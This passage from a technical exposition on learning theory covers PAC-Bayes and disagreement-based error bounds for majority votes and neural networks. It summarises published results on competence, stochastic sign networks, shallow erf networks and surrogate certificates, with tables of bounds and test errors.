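The ratio also correlated strongly with how much voting helped. In six of eight experimental settings, its correlation with the relative reduction in error, (R(G) − R(B))/R(G), was at least 0.96. This is partly because R(B) ≥ R(G) − d for any ensemble. If five networks with an average risk of 0.05 disagree on 4% of examples, their vote cannot have a risk below 0.01.

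For an upper limit, Theisen and colleagues add an assumption that they call competence. Let W be the weight of the wrong voters on an example. An ensemble is competent if, for every t between 0 and 1/2,

Pr( t ≤ W < 1/2 ) ≥ Pr( 1/2 ≤ W ≤ 1 − t ).

Narrow wins for the correct side must be at least as common as equally narrow defeats. We can then pair every example that the vote gets wrong with one that it gets right by no larger a margin. The two wrong weights in each pair add up to at least 1, so the average of W is at least the error rate of the vote. This proves R(B) ≤ R(G), half the factor-two bound. A similar argument with W² gives, for K labels,

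R(B) ≤ (4(K − 1)/K) · ( R(G) − d/2 ).

With two labels, this bound equals 2R(G) − d, which is twice the joint error instead of four times. In the example with R(G) = 0.05, a competent two-label ensemble has a risk of at most 0.04 if d = 0.06, about half the C-bound. If d = 0.04, the formula gives 0.06, but the limit is 0.05 because a competent ensemble's risk is never higher than R(G).

When Theisen and colleagues estimated both bounds on held-out data, theirs was lower than the multi-class C-bound in every case except random forests on MNIST. Their bound assumes competence, which held in most of their tests, with slight violations on two of the BERT tasks that may be noise. But competence is a property of the unknown distribution of examples, so the bound is a certificate only if someone also certifies competence. The labelled data needed for that could be used to count the vote's errors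 directly.

A high average disagreement also does not show which predictions are wrong. In *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, Bernardino and Aparicio (2026) simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 members to compare scores that could help a human reviewer find mistakes. When the reviewer could inspect 10% of the decisions, the share of errors caught was 13 to 65 percentage points lower with ranking by disagreement alone than with ranking by the entropy of the average prediction, which measures how evenly the ensemble spreads its probability over the labels. The simulations used one statistical model, so the gap may differ for trained networks.

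### Networks that are votes by construction

The vote among noisy copies of the MNIST network has another drawback. With infinitely many noisy ReLU networks, the majority label generally has no usable formula, and it may differ from the trained network's label. For some other activation functions, the average output can be calculated, so a deterministic network can be exactly equivalent to a majority vote.

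In 2019, Letarte, Germain and colleagues, in *Dichotomize and Generalize*, used units that output only the sign of their input. Suppose such a unit has weights v drawn from a Gaussian with mean w and variance 1 in each direction. Its average output for an input x is

E[ sgn(v·x) ] = erf( w·x / (√2·‖x‖) ),

where erf is the Gauss error function, a smooth S-shaped curve from −1 to 1. The sign function itself has no useful gradient, but its average does, so gradient descent can minimise the bound directly.

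With one hidden layer of n units, each input produces one of 2^n patterns of signs. The network's average output F(x) is a vote over these patterns, each weighted by its probability under the noise. For 100 units there are about 10^30 patterns, so the program samples between 10 and 10,000 of them instead of adding them all up.

For deeper networks, Letarte and colleagues also unfold the network into a tree, in which every path from input to output has its own copies of the units. This lets them compute the average layer by layer, but each weight then contributes to the divergence once per copy. With three hidden layers of 100 units each, the squared distance between the first layer's weights before and after training enters the divergence 10,000 times.

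The PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the Gibbs risk of the noisy networks, whose majority vote is the sign of F(x). Letarte and colleagues then use the fact that the majority vote's risk is at most twice the Gibbs risk. Their published bounds are for the Gibbs risk, so the bounds in this table are twice as large. The learned prior comes from training on half of the data.

| Task | Test error, ordinary tanh network | Test error, random prior | Bound on the vote, random prior | Test error, learned prior | Bound on the vote, learned prior |
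|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ads | 0.035 | 0.168 | 0.410 | 0.033 | 0.120 |
| Adult | 0.152 | 0.163 | 0.428 | 0.154 | 0.328 |
| MNIST, 1 against 7 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.080 | 0.004 | 0.020 |
| MNIST, 4 against 9 | 0.013 | 0.040 | 0.278 | 0.017 | 0.056 |
| MNIST, low against high digits | 0.018 | 0.052 | 0.320 | 0.027 | 0.066 |

All of these bounds are below 1/2. On low against high digits, the Gibbs bound with a random prior is 0.160, almost the same as Dziugaite and Roy's 0.161, and doubles to 0.320. However, the networks had to be trained to minimise the bound. When Letarte and colleagues instead minimised the training error of the same architecture and chose its settings on a validation set, test errors were about as low as the tanh network's, but the bounds were trivial on every data set except Adult, where the Gibbs bound was 0.606.

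The C-bound would be easy to compute here, because the average of F(x)² is 1 − 2d, but the same condition on d applies.

In *Non-Vacuous Generalisation Bounds for Shallow Neural Networks* (2022), Biggs and Guedj sought bounds for networks trained by ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Their networks have one hidden layer and, for two labels, use erf as the activation function, so each hidden unit equals the average output of a noisy sign unit. To draw a voter, they pick a hidden unit with probability proportional to the size of its output weight, add Gaussian noise to its input weights, and return the resulting sign, reversed if the output weight is negative. The average of these voters is the network's output divided by a constant, so the trained network is exactly their majority vote.

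A single hidden unit is a weak classifier, with an error that may be close to 1/2. Biggs and Guedj therefore let T independently drawn units vote on each prediction, bound the risk of this random vote, and double the bound. A larger T reduces the vote's error but increases the divergence, which is multiplied by T, as in the N-voter bound. For more than two labels, they use a related construction that needs a small extra assumption and also covers GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU.

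| Activation and data | Bound, prior fixed in advance | Bound, learned prior | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| erf, MNIST with two labels | 0.837 | 0.286 | 0.038 |
| erf, MNIST with ten labels | 0.772 | 0.490 | 0.046 |
| GELU, MNIST with ten labels | 0.693 | 0.293 | 0.043 |
| erf, Fashion-MNIST with two labels | 0.426 | 0.297 | 0.085 |
| erf, Fashion-MNIST with ten labels | 0.984 | 0.727 | 0.150 |
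| GELU, Fashion-MNIST with ten labels | 0.976 | 0.568 | 0.153 |

Every bound is below 1, but three of those with a fixed prior are worse than random guessing (0.837 with two labels, and 0.984 and 0.976 with ten). With a learned prior, all six are better than guessing. These six are about 3.5 to 11 times the test error, a much larger ratio than for the Gibbs certificates with learned priors, but they apply to a deterministic network trained without regard to the bound.

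Biggs and Guedj suggest more sophisticated tools for majority votes as future work. The C-bound can be small even when every voter is weak, and it would only double the divergence instead of multiplying it by T, but its certified version is most fragile when margins are small. If the hidden units have an average error of 0.45, the certified limit on R(G) reaches 1/2 at 0.005 nats per example, which makes the C-bound useless. With 60,000 examples, that allows only about 300 nats in total.

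### Certifying a network through a surrogate

Disagreement can also extend a guarantee from one classifier to another. Let f be the network we want to certify and h a surrogate, a different classifier with a good certificate of its own. Whenever f is wrong, either h is wrong too or the two give different labels, so

R(f) ≤ R(h) + Pr( f(x) ≠ h(x) ).

The last term needs no labels. If we count disagreements on a fresh unlabelled sample, the binomial bound limits their true rate.

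Here less disagreement is better, while for the C-bound more is better at a given average error. Take classifiers with a risk of 0.05 again:

| Disagreement | C-bound for a vote among such classifiers | Bound for f through a surrogate h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.120 | 0.09 |
| 0.06 | 0.080 | 0.11 |

When there are two labels and two voters disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. At a fixed average error, voters that disagree more therefore share fewer errors. But when a surrogate h is used to certify f, every disagreement between them is a possible error of f that the certificate for h does not cover.

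The earlier inequality R(B) ≤ R(G) + d is also a surrogate bound, with a random voter as the surrogate for the vote. Theisen and colleagues show that a random voter disagrees with the vote no more often than with another random voter, so the inequality holds for any number of labels.

The same reasoning improves on both bounds for the MNIST network. Suppose noisy copies, with new noise for each image, disagree with the trained network on 300 of 10,000 fresh unlabelled images. The disagreement rate is then at most 0.033 with 95% confidence, so the trained network's risk is at most 0.161 + 0.033 ≈ 0.19. This bound is well below the 0.32 from the factor of two, and it applies to the network people would use. It is still about ten times that network's test error because the surrogate's bound is loose.

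Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, tested several kinds of surrogate. Their targets were a convolutional network for MNIST with a test error of 0.50% and an 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.84%. After removing a validation set, they set aside a fifth of the remaining training images and used them, without their labels, to measure disagreement. The table gives bounds on the targets' error rates, in per cent, at 99% confidence.

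| Surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random subset, tested on the rest | 1.79 | 17.36 |
| Compressed network | 3.45 | 35.06 |
| Network trained on a subset chosen by the Pick-To-Learn algorithm | 3.90 | 57.13 |
| Gibbs classifier with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.83 | 28.13 |
| Network trained on a subset chosen by the best of three other methods | 21.50 | 81.72 |

A norm-based bound for the same two networks was above one million, even when expressed as a fraction rather than a percentage. The surrogate bounds are all better than guessing, and they place no restrictions on the target's architecture or training. They hold even if the target memorised its labelled training data, because they do not depend on the target's complexity.

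On CIFAR-10, the compressed network had a certificate of 20.15% and a test error of 14.95%, and the disagreement term added another 15 points, about as much as the surrogate's own risk. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, because a surrogate that errs 9 points more often than the target must disagree with it on at least 9% of examples. The bound therefore gets looser when the target is more accurate than its surrogate. Bazinet and colleagues acknowledge that a good surrogate for a very complex model can be hard to find.

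Most of these surrogates' accuracy also comes from data that their certificates take as given. For the compressed and Gibbs surrogates, Bazinet and colleagues first trained a network on between 20% and 70% of the data, and the surrogates learned little more after that. The compressed changes took only 30 to 40 bytes, and the Gibbs classifiers had divergences of 4.7 and 1.6 nats. The best surrogate was trained on a random subset and has an ordinary test-set bound.

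If the held-out images had labels, testing the target on them directly would be better. At the measured test errors, the binomial bound from such a test would be about 0.7% for MNIST and 6.4% for CIFAR-10. The method is therefore useful when new labels are hard to get but new inputs are easy to get. On MNIST, about 1,000 unlabelled images were enough, since the bounds varied a lot with fewer and improved little with more.

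The surrogate can also learn from the unlabelled data by imitating the target. Bazinet and colleagues tried this with two language models, DistilBERT and GPT-2, trained to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The surrogates were compressed updates of about 2 kilobytes. Because the surrogate now depends on both samples, the length of its file counts twice, once in its certificate and once in the limit on the disagreement. On a smooth loss that cannot exceed 0.18, DistilBERT had a bound of 0.059 and a test loss of 0.012, while GPT-2 had a bound of 0.152 and a test loss of 0.010.

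Disagreement can be informative even when neither model has a useful certificate. Bazinet and colleagues stored the weights of the two review classifiers at lower precision to save memory and computing time. For each classifier, the best 4-bit version had a certified disagreement of about 2% with the original, so its risk is at most about two percentage points higher, whatever the original's risk is.
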